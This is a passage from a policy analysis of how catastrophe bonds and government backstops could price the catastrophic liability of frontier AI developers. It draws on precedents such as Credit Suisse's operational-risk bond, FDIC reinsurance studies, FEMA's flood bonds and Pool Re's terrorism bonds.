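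Trout concluded, to his surprise, that limited liability is not the industry's main incentive problem, and he now gives more weight to the race for market share. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. A company in that race may care less about the premium than about the time and secrecy it would lose to investors' audits.

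Unsettled law can also prevent a sale. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year. If the developer's lawyers expect courts to hold the developer liable one time in five, the cover is worth about 0.2% of the insured amount a year to the developer. Investors who fear that courts will always hold the developer liable want at least 1%, so there is no price both sides will accept, even though they agree on the chance of a disaster.

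A large developer can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that covers only its parent. A captive costs less than market cover and lets the developer share less information. The mutual that Dattani and others propose would also keep the risk within the industry. Either a captive or a mutual could sponsor a bond to pass on its largest losses, but developers that already had such insurance would need the bond less.

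### Mandatory cover

Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover as a condition of a licence, much as operators of nuclear plants and offshore drilling rigs must show that they can pay for accidents. Whether such a rule produced a bond market would depend on its details.

Trout prefers a narrow insurance mandate to a broad one. A broad mandate might require many companies to carry about $100 million of liability cover, but let insurers exclude catastrophes and let companies use captives, which are insurers they own. The largest developers would then insure themselves, and no market price would emerge. The narrow mandate would apply only to the few companies at the frontier, require at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and bar captives.

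For five developers, this would come to $10 billion of cover, twenty times the upper end of Reti and Weil's initial estimate and about 15% of the catastrophe bond market. Trout expects such a rule to lead to a mutual, or to a joint underwriting association, in which the government makes insurers share the risk. The rule would also accept only insurers with a high financial strength rating. A bond's special purpose vehicle might not qualify unless the law accepted its collateral in place of a rating.

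A government that mainly wants a market price could require much less. If each of the five developers had to sponsor $100 million of bonds with a standard trigger, the market would need to absorb only $500 million. The rule would have to specify bonds, because developers might be able to buy ordinary insurance for that amount.

Requiring developers to sponsor bonds would bring in those that would otherwise stay out, making the prices more representative. But a company that must buy coverage will pay almost anything for it. If only three or four funds are willing to invest, the spread could mostly reflect how scarce their money is. If nobody invests, the government has to waive the rule or stop the developer from operating. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory".

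### When the riskiest developer gains most

Trout observes that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry. A developer's engineers may know about failed tests and near misses that no investor has heard of, and insider-trading rules and employment contracts would probably stop them from trading on that knowledge. Investors therefore have to worry about why a developer wants to sell them its risk.

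Suppose each of five developers knows its own expected loss: 0.5% a year for A, 1% for B, 2% for C, 3% for D and 6% for E. Investors know the five figures but not which developer each belongs to. They ask for the average expected loss of the developers selling bonds, plus 2 percentage points. Each developer will pay at most 3 percentage points more than its own expected loss.

| Developers selling bonds | Average expected loss | Spread | Developers that leave |
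|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 2.5% | 4.5% | A and B |
| C, D, E | 3.7% | 5.7% | C |
| D, E | 4.5% | 6.5% | D |
| E | 6% | 8% | None |

A would pay no more than 3.5% and B no more than 4%, so both refuse the first offer. The remaining developers are riskier on average, so investors raise the spread, and C leaves too. In the end only E, the most dangerous developer, has a bond. Economists call this adverse selection. An observer who subtracts the 2 points from E's spread estimates E's risk correctly, but would overestimate the industry's average risk by a factor of 2.4 by applying that figure to every developer.

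The result depends on how much developers want cover. If each would pay 4 percentage points above its expected loss, all five would accept the first offer of 4.5%. Developers' weak motives for buying cover, described above, therefore make adverse selection more likely.

Developers may also misjudge their own risk. Trout lists overconfidence as one of this young industry's biases. If E wrongly believed that its expected loss was 0.5%, it would refuse the first offer along with A, and the market would have no price for the most dangerous company. Investors couldn't tell whether a developer had stayed out because it was safe or because it was overconfident.

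### Disclosure, audits and retained losses

Disclosure could reverse the process. If A could prove that its expected loss was 0.5%, investors would accept a spread of 2.5% and A would buy cover. The average expected loss of the other four would be 3%, so B would face a spread of 5% unless it proved its own figure. C and D would then have the same reason to disclose theirs. Only E would gain from staying silent, but once the others had disclosed, investors could infer from its silence that it had the highest expected loss.

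In practice, no developer can prove its expected loss, and safe developers also have reasons for secrecy, because details of their safeguards could help attackers, competitors and plaintiffs. Trout and colleagues warn that companies facing lawsuits may suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and see signs of this in cyber insurance. If every developer's lawyers recommended silence, investors could not safely treat it as a sign of danger.

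Outside auditors could check some claims without publishing the details. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, proposes in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems against auditable standards. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments also share summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of how much a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Private evaluators could not produce these scores, so sharing them would give investors new information.

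Investors would still have to interpret the results, and even professionals may be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the comparison is rough.

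A developer could also show confidence by keeping part of the risk. Keeping half of the losses on a $100 million layer would cost A an average of $250,000 a year and E $3 million. Investors could offer developers that did so a discount on the spread that is large enough to attract A but too small to attract E. Retained losses also give the developer a reason to stay careful after the sale. The signal is weaker from a company that a disaster would bankrupt, because it would not pay its full share.

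These remedies support Trout and colleagues' judgement that a bond market cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. Several of them work for organisations that sell insurance or promote AI audits, but their argument doesn't depend on that. If investors can't tell A from E, they need an assessment before they can set a sensible spread. Investors' own knowledge can then improve on the assessment, if it is worth the cost of acquiring.

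### What research would earn

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that a market price can't reflect all available information if information is costly. If it did, investors couldn't recover what they spent on research, so they wouldn't do any. The price therefore has to stay inaccurate enough for research to be profitable.

On $500 million of AI bonds, a one-percentage-point error in the spread is worth at most $5 million a year to all investors together. Suppose two specialists who can judge developers' security cost a fund $1 million a year. The fund would have to hold $100 million of the bonds, a fifth of the market, to recover that cost. If ten funds each hired such a team, they would together spend $10 million a year competing for at most $5 million. A one-point error across the whole $67.6 billion catastrophe bond market is worth $676 million a year, enough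 to pay for many analysts.

An error of one percentage point can be serious for a government. If investors assume an expected loss of 2% and the true figure is 3%, the danger is 50% greater than they think. A ten-point error would be worth $50 million a year and would probably attract attention. Investors might therefore notice a gross mistake but leave errors of a point or two uncorrected.

Hedge funds that trade AI shares already study the developers, so assessing a bond would cost them less than it would cost other investors. But their analysts mostly need to forecast revenue, and knowing how many customers a company will have next year doesn't help much in judging whether someone could steal its models.

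The price may also reflect bad news more slowly than good news. Investors who think the spread is too high can buy more bonds, but those who think it is too low can only sell the bonds they own or sell short. Short sellers have to borrow bonds, and a $100 million issue held by a few funds would leave hardly any to borrow. The most worried investors would stay away, and the price would reflect the views of the less worried. A small market would also take little money to manipulate, which matters more once a government's premiums depend on the price.

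### Who may buy, and who can trade

For *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital for cyber re/insurance*, Johansmeyer interviewed twelve managers of insurance-linked funds between March and October 2023, shortly before the first tradable cyber bonds. They managed $48.6 billion, almost half the market. Eight discussed liquidity, the ease of selling an investment. Four had funds that were required to hold liquid instruments, with limited exceptions. One manager said that end investors first ask whether a market is liquid, and that most lose interest if it isn't.

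The managers distinguished between bonds that investors are allowed to trade and bonds they can actually sell. The Rule 144A format is often enough to satisfy a fund's rules. One manager said liquidity mattered to him only because it let him put a bond into a fund restricted to liquid assets. An AI bond in this format could therefore attract money and still rarely trade. That would suit a developer that wanted cover, but a government would go months without a new price.

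Even a willing buyer may decide that a trade is not worth the analysis it requires. One manager described a one-year bond with a 15% coupon and four months left. The buyer of a $10 million holding would earn 5%, or $500,000, which "would hardly cover the soft costs of the relevant analysis". An AI bond would probably need more analysis than a cyber bond, because the buyer would have to catch up on every model the developer had released since the bond was first sold.

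Small bonds are also expensive to issue for their size, because lawyers, modellers and intermediaries charge fees that are partly fixed. Fees of $2 million would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to the cost of a three-year, $75 million bond, but only 0.3 points for a $236 million bond, the average size in the second quarter of 2026. Issuing a separate bond for each developer would make developers easier to compare, but it would cost more and each bond would be harder to trade.

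The interviews were not about AI, and they took place before investors had much experience of cyber bonds. The four managers who didn't mention liquidity had all dealt with cyber risk already, so liquidity may matter less to investors who have committed to a new risk. Investors' comments about AI in 2026 are weak evidence of their appetite for a frontier AI bond, because they were mainly about insuring data centres and using AI in their own work. Man Group's defence of existing cyber bonds concerned a risk that investors already held.

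### Credit Suisse's operational risk bond

Investors have already bought a bond on a risk that outsiders could hardly check. In 2016, Credit Suisse bought insurance from Zurich against operational risk, which includes fraud, accounting errors, computer failures and improper business practices. Zurich passed most of the risk to investors through a vehicle called Operational Re.

The bonds covered losses above 3.5 billion Swiss francs in a year, and no single event could trigger them. According to Artemis' *Operational Re Ltd*, the chance of a total loss was about 1 in 1,200 a year in the bank's internal model, and expected losses were between 0.15% and 0.2%. Investors would not have lost money in any year from 2001 to 2014, based on the bank's record.

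Credit Suisse had hoped to sell 630 million francs of bonds but sold 220 million, half with a coupon of 4.5% and half with 5.5%. The coupons were more than 20 times the expected loss and about twice the spread that Lane's formula gives for such a remote risk. Artemis' *Operational Re, Credit Suisse’s op-risk cat bond, settles at CHF220m* reports that most specialist catastrophe bond investors did not invest, and that many managers called the risk hard or impossible to quantify. Hedge funds that specialise in helping banks meet capital rules bought much of the riskier half.

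Investors received about 11 million francs a year in coupons, while the expected payout was less than half a million. Artemis notes that the Swiss regulator had approved the insurance within the bank's capital model. This gave the bank an unusual reason to accept the price, since it could hold less capital against operational risk. AI developers face no such capital requirement. A government could create demand for bonds, without making them compulsory, by introducing a capital requirement and letting bonds count towards it.

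In 2021, Credit Suisse lost billions when the investment firm Archegos collapsed, and the failure of the finance company Greensill caused further trouble. The bank's catastrophe bonds then in circulation, from a third deal in 2020, had been quoted at face value as recently as March 2021, according to BloombergQuint's *Credit Suisse Woes Sink Catastrophe Bonds Tied to Bank’s Risks*. Bids for one tranche later fell as low as 60 cents on the dollar. If investors expected to lose either everything or nothing, that price implied up to a 40% chance of loss, ignoring interest and any charge for risk.

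Yet Artemis' *No Archegos or Greensill exposure for Credit Suisse's operational risk cat bonds* later reported that the losses that counted under the policy never reached 4% of the amount needed to trigger even the riskiest bonds. Investors got all their money back. Full repayment alone doesn't prove that the price was wrong, but losses this far below the threshold suggest that investors didn't know how the contract would treat the two scandals. Artemis reported at the time that confusion over the trigger partly caused the fall, and that only a "sliver" of the bonds had traded at 60 cents. The price reflected the bank's publicly reported troubles but was a poor guide to the bond's own risk.

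When Credit Suisse sold a fourth set of bonds in January 2023, the policy excluded losses from any event already discovered and from new events with the same cause, which protected new investors from past scandals. A similar clause in an AI bond would exclude harm from flaws the developer had already found, so the bond's price would not reflect some of the best-known dangers.

The series ended after UBS took over its sponsor, Credit Suisse. In March 2023, when the takeover had been agreed, a rating agency's analyst said he expected the cover to pass to UBS, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2023). It did not, and Artemis' *Operational Re IV cat bonds redeemed following UBS acquisition of Credit Suisse* reports that investors were repaid after the first year. With only five AI developers as sponsors, one merger could remove a fifth of the prices.

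### What a failed sale would mean

Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy AI bonds at plausible prices, that would be a sign that the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

The Credit Suisse sale shows how hard such a signal is to interpret. Investors bought only 35% of what the bank first offered. The bank turned out to be in worse shape than it looked, but the losses covered by its bonds never came close to the threshold. Demand later recovered without any sign that the risk had fallen. The third deal raised $461 million, according to Artemis' *Operational Re III Ltd*, about twice as much as the first. Investors may have held back in 2016 because the risk was unfamiliar, they couldn't check the bank's model, or their funds' rules didn't allow them to buy.

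An AI bond could fail for any of these reasons, or because its trigger is too vague, the issue is too small to trade, or investors are already heavily exposed to AI shares. A failure should worry a government less if bonds covering low risks would often fail too.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the danger is high, and that a bond would fail to sell 80% of the time if so. If a bond would fail only 10% of the time when the danger is low, a failed sale should raise their estimate to

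(20% × 80%) ÷ (20% × 80% + 80% × 10%) ≈ 67%.

If a vague trigger and restrictive fund rules would make it fail 60% of the time even when the danger is low, the same failure should raise their estimate only to 25%. The second case seems closer to the truth for a first AI bond.

A sponsor could make a failed AI bond offering more informative by offering, at the same time, a bond of the same size, length and format that covers a familiar risk, such as earthquake damage to the developer's data centres. If neither sold, the problem would probably be the size, the format or the state of the market. If only the earthquake bond sold, investors would be objecting to the AI risk or its trigger.

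The sponsor should also publish the bids. If investors rejected a spread of 14% but offered to buy at 25%, officials would have a price to analyse. If investors made no offer at any spread, the sponsor could ask them why. An investor might answer that its fund can't hold the bond, which would not be evidence about the danger from AI.

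## Using the price to set a government premium

If an AI bond sells, a government could use its spread to calculate the indemnity fee it charges developers for covering their largest losses. The usual model for such cover is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on nuclear accidents. As Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. CSIS proposes the same structure for AI, with an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes federal reinsurance on top of mandatory private insurance and an industry pool. Under any such plan, the government has to decide how much to charge.

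### From the spread to the bill

Suppose the government promises to cover AI developers' losses between $20 billion and $120 billion, a layer of $100 billion. It sells investors 0.5% of this layer as a $500 million bond. If a disaster costs $70 billion, the government owes $50 billion and investors lose $250 million, half their principal. The bond covers the same share of every dollar in the layer, so investors and the government always lose the same percentage of the most they could lose. Officials therefore don't have to extrapolate from small disasters to large ones.

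Investors ask for a spread of 8%, which costs the government $40 million a year. At that rate, the whole layer would cost

$40 million ÷ 0.5% = $8 billion a year.

This figure includes the risk load. To estimate the expected cost alone, officials divide it by a multiple.

| Multiple | Implied expected loss | Yearly bill for the layer | Equal share for each of five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | $4 billion | $800 million |
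| 4 | 2% | $2 billion | $400 million |
| 8 | 1% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Risk load not removed | – | $8 billion | $1.6 billion |

Investors have bought catastrophe bonds at all these multiples, so the spread alone can't tell officials which row is right.

The $8 billion is also somewhat hypothetical, because the $100 billion layer is larger than the entire catastrophe bond market. Funds might add $500 million of AI risk to their portfolios at 8%, but they would want a much higher rate to take on the whole layer, if they could do it at all.

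The idea of scaling up the price of a small purchase predates frontier AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers when a US bank fails, and charges banks premiums for this. The FDIC's *Private Reinsurance Feasibility Study* (1993) describes an ideal case in which a reinsurer would bear 10% of the FDIC's loss if a particular bank failed. The FDIC would multiply the reinsurer's premium by ten and charge the bank the result. An earlier US Treasury report suggested buying "just enough private reinsurance to serve as an overall price-indicator".

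### Expected loss or full price

If officials settle on a multiple of 4, should they charge developers $2 billion or $8 billion?

One argument for the lower figure is that governments can bear large losses more cheaply than investors. They can borrow after a disaster and repay over decades, while bond investors must put up all the money in advance. Insurance Journal's *Is a Federal Reinsurance Backstop the Answer to Home Insurance Challenges?* (2026) describes a plan for a federal reinsurer, US Re, that would use this borrowing capacity to steady the home insurance market. Florida already has a public fund that reinsures hurricane losses, and the fund says it can offer cover below private market prices (FHCF, 2025).

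The argument for the higher figure is that cheap cover is a subsidy. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues criticize the US government's terrorism backstop for this and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, in which people take more risk when someone else bears the cost. Taxpayers also dislike losing money at a bad time. If an AI disaster cut their incomes by 5%, each dollar would be worth about 1.17 times as much to them afterwards, under the risk aversion assumption used in the pension fund example. An expected loss of 2% would then justify a fee of about 2.3%, or $2.3 billion.

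Much of the remaining $5.7 billion would compensate investors for things that cost the government little, such as holding a bond that is hard to sell. This is a reason to set the fee close to the expected loss. But investors may also charge more because they think the disaster is more likely than the modelling firm estimates. If officials treat that part of the spread as risk load and remove it, they will undercharge developers.

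A fee based on the full price would also rise and fall with the supply of capital. Artemis' *Florida Citizens renews $2.82bn of reinsurance & cat bonds* (2026) reports that Florida's state-run property insurer paid roughly 30% less for new cover in 2026 than similar cover would have cost a year earlier. The same fall in the AI bond's spread would cut the full-price fee from $8 billion to $5.6 billion, and the lower fee from $2 billion to $1.4 billion if officials kept dividing by 4. They could average several years' spreads, but the fee would then respond slowly to real changes in the danger.

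### Dividing the bill among developers

An industry-wide bond has one spread for all developers, so officials can't tell from it how much each developer adds to the risk. An expected loss of 2% could mean that each of five developers contributes 0.4%, in which case each should pay $400 million of the $2 billion bill. It could also mean that one contributes 1.6% and the others 0.1% each, in which case that developer should pay $1.6 billion and the others $100 million each. If the five split the bill equally, a developer that made itself safer would also receive only a fifth of any reduction in the bill.

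The FDIC faced the same problem with pools of banks. Reinsurers liked pools because they would know in advance which risks they were combining, but a single price for a pool could not show which banks were riskier. The FDIC therefore considered asking reinsurers to bid on each bank separately. It thought these bids could be useful even if they were too high or too low overall, because they would still show which banks reinsurers considered safer.

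A government could similarly sell a small bond on each developer and use the spreads to divide the bill. Simply dividing it in proportion to the spreads would favour the dangerous developer, however, because rare losses carry higher multiples. Under Lane's formula, an all-or-nothing bond with a 1.6% chance of loss has a spread of about 8.7%, and one with a 0.1% chance has a spread of about 1.9%. The dangerous developer would pay

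8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 4 × 1.9) ≈ 53%

of the bill instead of 80%, and each of the others would pay $233 million instead of $100 million. Officials would have to remove the risk load from each spread before dividing the bill.

### What public bodies have done with the price

#### US deposit insurance

In early 1993 the FDIC asked for comments on a pilot programme and sent the proposal to every bank and savings association it insured. It received 35 letters in the first round, only two of them from insurance companies. Eleven respondents supported private reinsurance or saw merit in it, and fourteen opposed it or had serious reservations. The FDIC decided to continue the work, but said it would not pass reinsurers' prices directly to banks until it had more information.

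One of its concerns was that reinsurers would charge for what it called regulatory risk. The FDIC helps decide when a bank has failed and sells the bank's assets afterwards, so its actions affect the loss. Investors in an AI bond would have a similar worry if the government decided how generously to compensate victims. If the government would be generous, the extra spread would reflect a real cost to taxpayers, but developers couldn't reduce that cost by being careful.

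American Banker's *FDIC Study Backs Reinsuring Funds* reports that the subject was then largely dropped until November 2000, when the FDIC hired consultants for a second study. The consultants surveyed 28 leading reinsurers and estimated that the FDIC could buy more than $5 billion of cover. They gave example prices of $4 million a year for $2 billion of low-risk cover (0.2%) and $10 million a year for $500 million of cover on riskier banks (2%). Art Murton, who ran the FDIC's insurance division, said such prices could help the FDIC set banks' premiums.

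But the reinsurers did not want exposure to the failure of one or a few large banks. The consultants recommended excluding the 100 largest institutions or limiting how much any one failure could add to a claim. This is a bad sign for AI, because nearly all the risk the government wants to price comes from a few large companies.

The U.S. Code still allows the FDIC to reinsure up to 10% of its loss on a bank and to base that bank's premium on the cost of that reinsurance. An AI fee based on the same idea would therefore have a legal precedent, but the FDIC's experience suggests that suitable bids are harder to get than permission to use them.

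#### Flood insurance

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the National Flood Insurance Program, came closer to the structure in the worked example with its FloodSmart Re catastrophe bonds. Each bond covered a percentage of the program's losses from a named storm. The 2024 issue covered 10% of losses between $8 billion and $9 billion and 23.75% of losses between $9 billion and $11 billion, $575 million in all. FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Program's Reinsurance Program* gives the first-year premium as $88.43 million, or 15.4% of the cover.

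At the same rate, the full $3 billion between $8 billion and $11 billion would cost about $460 million a year. This estimate is rough because FEMA publishes one premium for both parts of the layer, and the lower part is more likely to suffer a loss. A government that wants to use an AI bond's price should cover the same percentage throughout the layer or publish a separate price for each part.

FEMA bought cover through the bonds but didn't use their price to set its own premiums. It wanted another source of money for claims and less need for Treasury loans, and it says the placements it had made by early 2022 did not raise policyholders' rates. Passing the market price on to them could have changed their rates a lot. The first-year premium FEMA paid was 10.7% of the cover in 2019 and 18.3% in 2023, even though the 2023 bond started to pay at $7 billion of losses, compared with $6 billion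 for the 2019 bond. The 2023 sale came in the expensive market after Hurricane Ian.

In January 2025, FEMA bought $757.8 million of ordinary reinsurance for $139.9 million (FEMA, 2025), but it halted work on a catastrophe bond planned for that year, so the supply of new bond prices stopped. Sources told Artemis that FEMA halted the work because of closer oversight of federal spending and general cuts. A government that relied on an AI bond to set its fee would need a backup method in case it stopped issuing the bond.

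Older FloodSmart Re bonds still had prices, but these mostly reflected a past storm rather than the chance of another flood. Artemis' *FloodSmart Re cat bonds extended further* reports that some traded at 20 to 40 cents on the dollar because the programme's losses from Hurricane Helene in 2024 had passed the level at which the bonds start to pay out. After an AI disaster, officials would similarly have to ignore the old bond and sell a new one to learn what investors thought about future risk.

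#### Terrorism in Britain

Pool Re, which reinsures terrorism risk in Great Britain with the government's backing, has sponsored catastrophe bonds since 2019. As with AI misuse, people cause terrorism losses deliberately and can change their methods. In 2025, investors supplied £100 million at a price of 5.90%, according to Pool Re (2025). Artemis' *Baltic PCC Limited (Series 2025-1)* lists an indemnity trigger and names RMS as the modelling firm. Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro* reports that Pool Re sold a fourth bond for another £100 million in 2026.

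Pool Re says the bond is meant to protect taxpayers by sharing more of the risk with private investors. Artemis reports that Pool Re bought more private cover in 2025 partly because the terms of its agreement with the Treasury had changed. The bond is not designed to show what the Treasury should charge for its own guarantee. According to Artemis, it sits beneath Pool Re's £2.75 billion of other private reinsurance, so it covers smaller and more likely losses than those left to the government. A premium scaled up from the bond's 5.90% would therefore probably be too high for the Treasury's layer.

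Pool Re and FEMA show that public bodies can sell such bonds repeatedly, but neither has tested whether the price is a good basis for a fee.

### Setting the fee without a bond

#### Charging by size

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the others should cover the shortfall. A formula would score each company on measures such as the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. A company with 30% of the total score would pay $3 billion of a $10 billion shortfall.

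Nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster in advance, because the companies pay only afterwards. Friedman also expects them to monitor one another, since each would share the cost of the others' mistakes. But a disaster could leave the whole industry short of money just when it had to pay. FDD (2026) proposes a federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk that would also recover its costs through later payments, and a version for AI would have the same problem.

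A government could use a bond to set the total yearly fee and Friedman's formula to divide it among developers. But because the formula is based on size, a developer that protected its models better would pay the same, while one that trained a smaller but more dangerous model would pay less. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees under Price-Anderson, which were calculated by multiplying a nuclear plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Once a plant was built, its operator could not lower the fee by running it more safely.

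#### Asking experts

Trout would instead base the fee on a regular survey of experts, including developers. Companies that train models above a certain amount of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would have to take part. A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, experts would estimate how likely it was, and developers would pay the fee for each training run.

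Experts have little reason to think hard about such questions if nobody can check their answers for decades. Trout would pay them according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule devised by Drazen Prelec. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Respondents earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether a disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening within a year. Respondents predict on average that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Leaving aside a separate reward for accurate predictions, those who say yes score ln(30 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.41 and those who say no score ln(70 ÷ 80) ≈ −0.13. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so someone who believes the answer is yes will expect that answer to be more common than the rest predict. Honesty is therefore the best strategy, provided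 most other respondents are honest too.

Developers have a reason to lie, because lower estimates mean lower fees. If officials based the charge for the $100 billion layer on the average of 100 experts' estimates, and five developers answered 0% instead of 2%, the average would fall by 0.1 percentage points and the yearly bill by $100 million. Trout suggests making the survey rewards much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Most respondents would also have to be independent experts, and the government would fine anyone who colluded.

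The survey has clear advantages over a bond. Experts can give probabilities directly, so officials don't have to remove a risk load. Experts can also judge each developer separately and consider extinction, which investors have no reason to price. However, the scoring rule compares answers only with each other. If most experts honestly share the same mistake, they will still earn good scores, while investors who underestimate the danger can eventually lose money. Trout says the rule needs more testing.

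Officials could also use each method to check the other. If experts put the expected annual loss at 2% and the spread is 8%, the implied multiple of 4 is plausible. If experts put it at 10%, either they are too pessimistic or investors are underestimating the risk, because few people would knowingly accept an 8% spread on a bond with an expected loss of 10% a year. Officials would at least know there was a disagreement to investigate.

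#### Letting an agency decide

A government agency could also set the fee itself, using tests and inspections that investors can't see. Trout thinks this would be costly and that the agency would still know less than the developers. CSIS warns against authorising a backstop before anyone has collected proper loss data, and wants a national database of AI incidents first. Bond investors would have to work with the same poor data.

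A government fund could also come under pressure to stop charging premiums once it is large. The FDIC introduced premiums based on banks' capital and supervisors' judgements in 1993, but the law soon prevented it from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks once its insurance fund had reached a certain size. According to a history by the FDIC, more than 95% of institutions then paid nothing for almost ten years, until Congress changed the law in 2006. After ten years without a disaster, an AI fund would be large too, and developers would ask why they should keep paying, even if their newest models were more dangerous than earlier ones.

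### Bailouts and attempts to influence the fee

Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or leave disaster victims without help. Developers that expect a rescue have less reason to buy cover. For a developer whose share of the layer is $20 billion, with an expected annual loss of 2%, cover is worth $400 million a year if it would otherwise pay the losses itself. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the government would pay anyway, the cover is worth only $120 million. It would then refuse a voluntary fee of $400 million, which is why Trout wants participation to be compulsory. Expecting a rescue would also make developers less willing to sponsor their own bonds, which would leave officials with fewer prices to compare.

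Once the fee depends on a bond's spread, developers also have a reason to push the spread down. In the worked example, a fall of one percentage point would cut the bill by $250 million a year at a multiple of 4, and save each developer $50 million. A developer could do this by having a friendly fund buy the whole $500 million bond at 7% when other investors wanted 8%. The fund would give up only $5 million a year in spread, although it would also bear the risk of a disaster.

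Selling a larger bond would make this less attractive. If the government sold 5% of the layer instead of 0.5%, giving up one point of spread on the $5 billion bond would cost the developer $50 million a year, as much as it saved. But that bond would equal about 7% of the current catastrophe bond market, and five developers acting together would still save more than they gave up. The government could also ban developers and their affiliates from buying the bond. The FDIC planned a similar rule to stop banks' own insurance companies from reinsuring the banks.

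Developers might find it easier to influence the multiple than the spread. If they persuaded officials to divide by 8 instead of 4, the fee would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion without developers trading any bonds. The law could limit this by fixing a method in advance, such as using the average multiple on recent cyber bonds. That method would also adjust the fee when capital became cheaper across the market, but it would assume that investors charge for AI risk much as they do for cyber risk.

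Stopping developers from hiding bad news would be harder. Suppose a near miss led investors to raise their estimate of the expected loss from 2% to 2.5%. At a constant multiple, the bill would rise by $500 million a year, or $100 million for each developer. With an industry-wide bond, even a rival that discovered the near miss would pay more if it told anyone. CSIS notes that Illinois already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If a fee depended on the spread, the penalty for concealing an incident would have to outweigh the saving.
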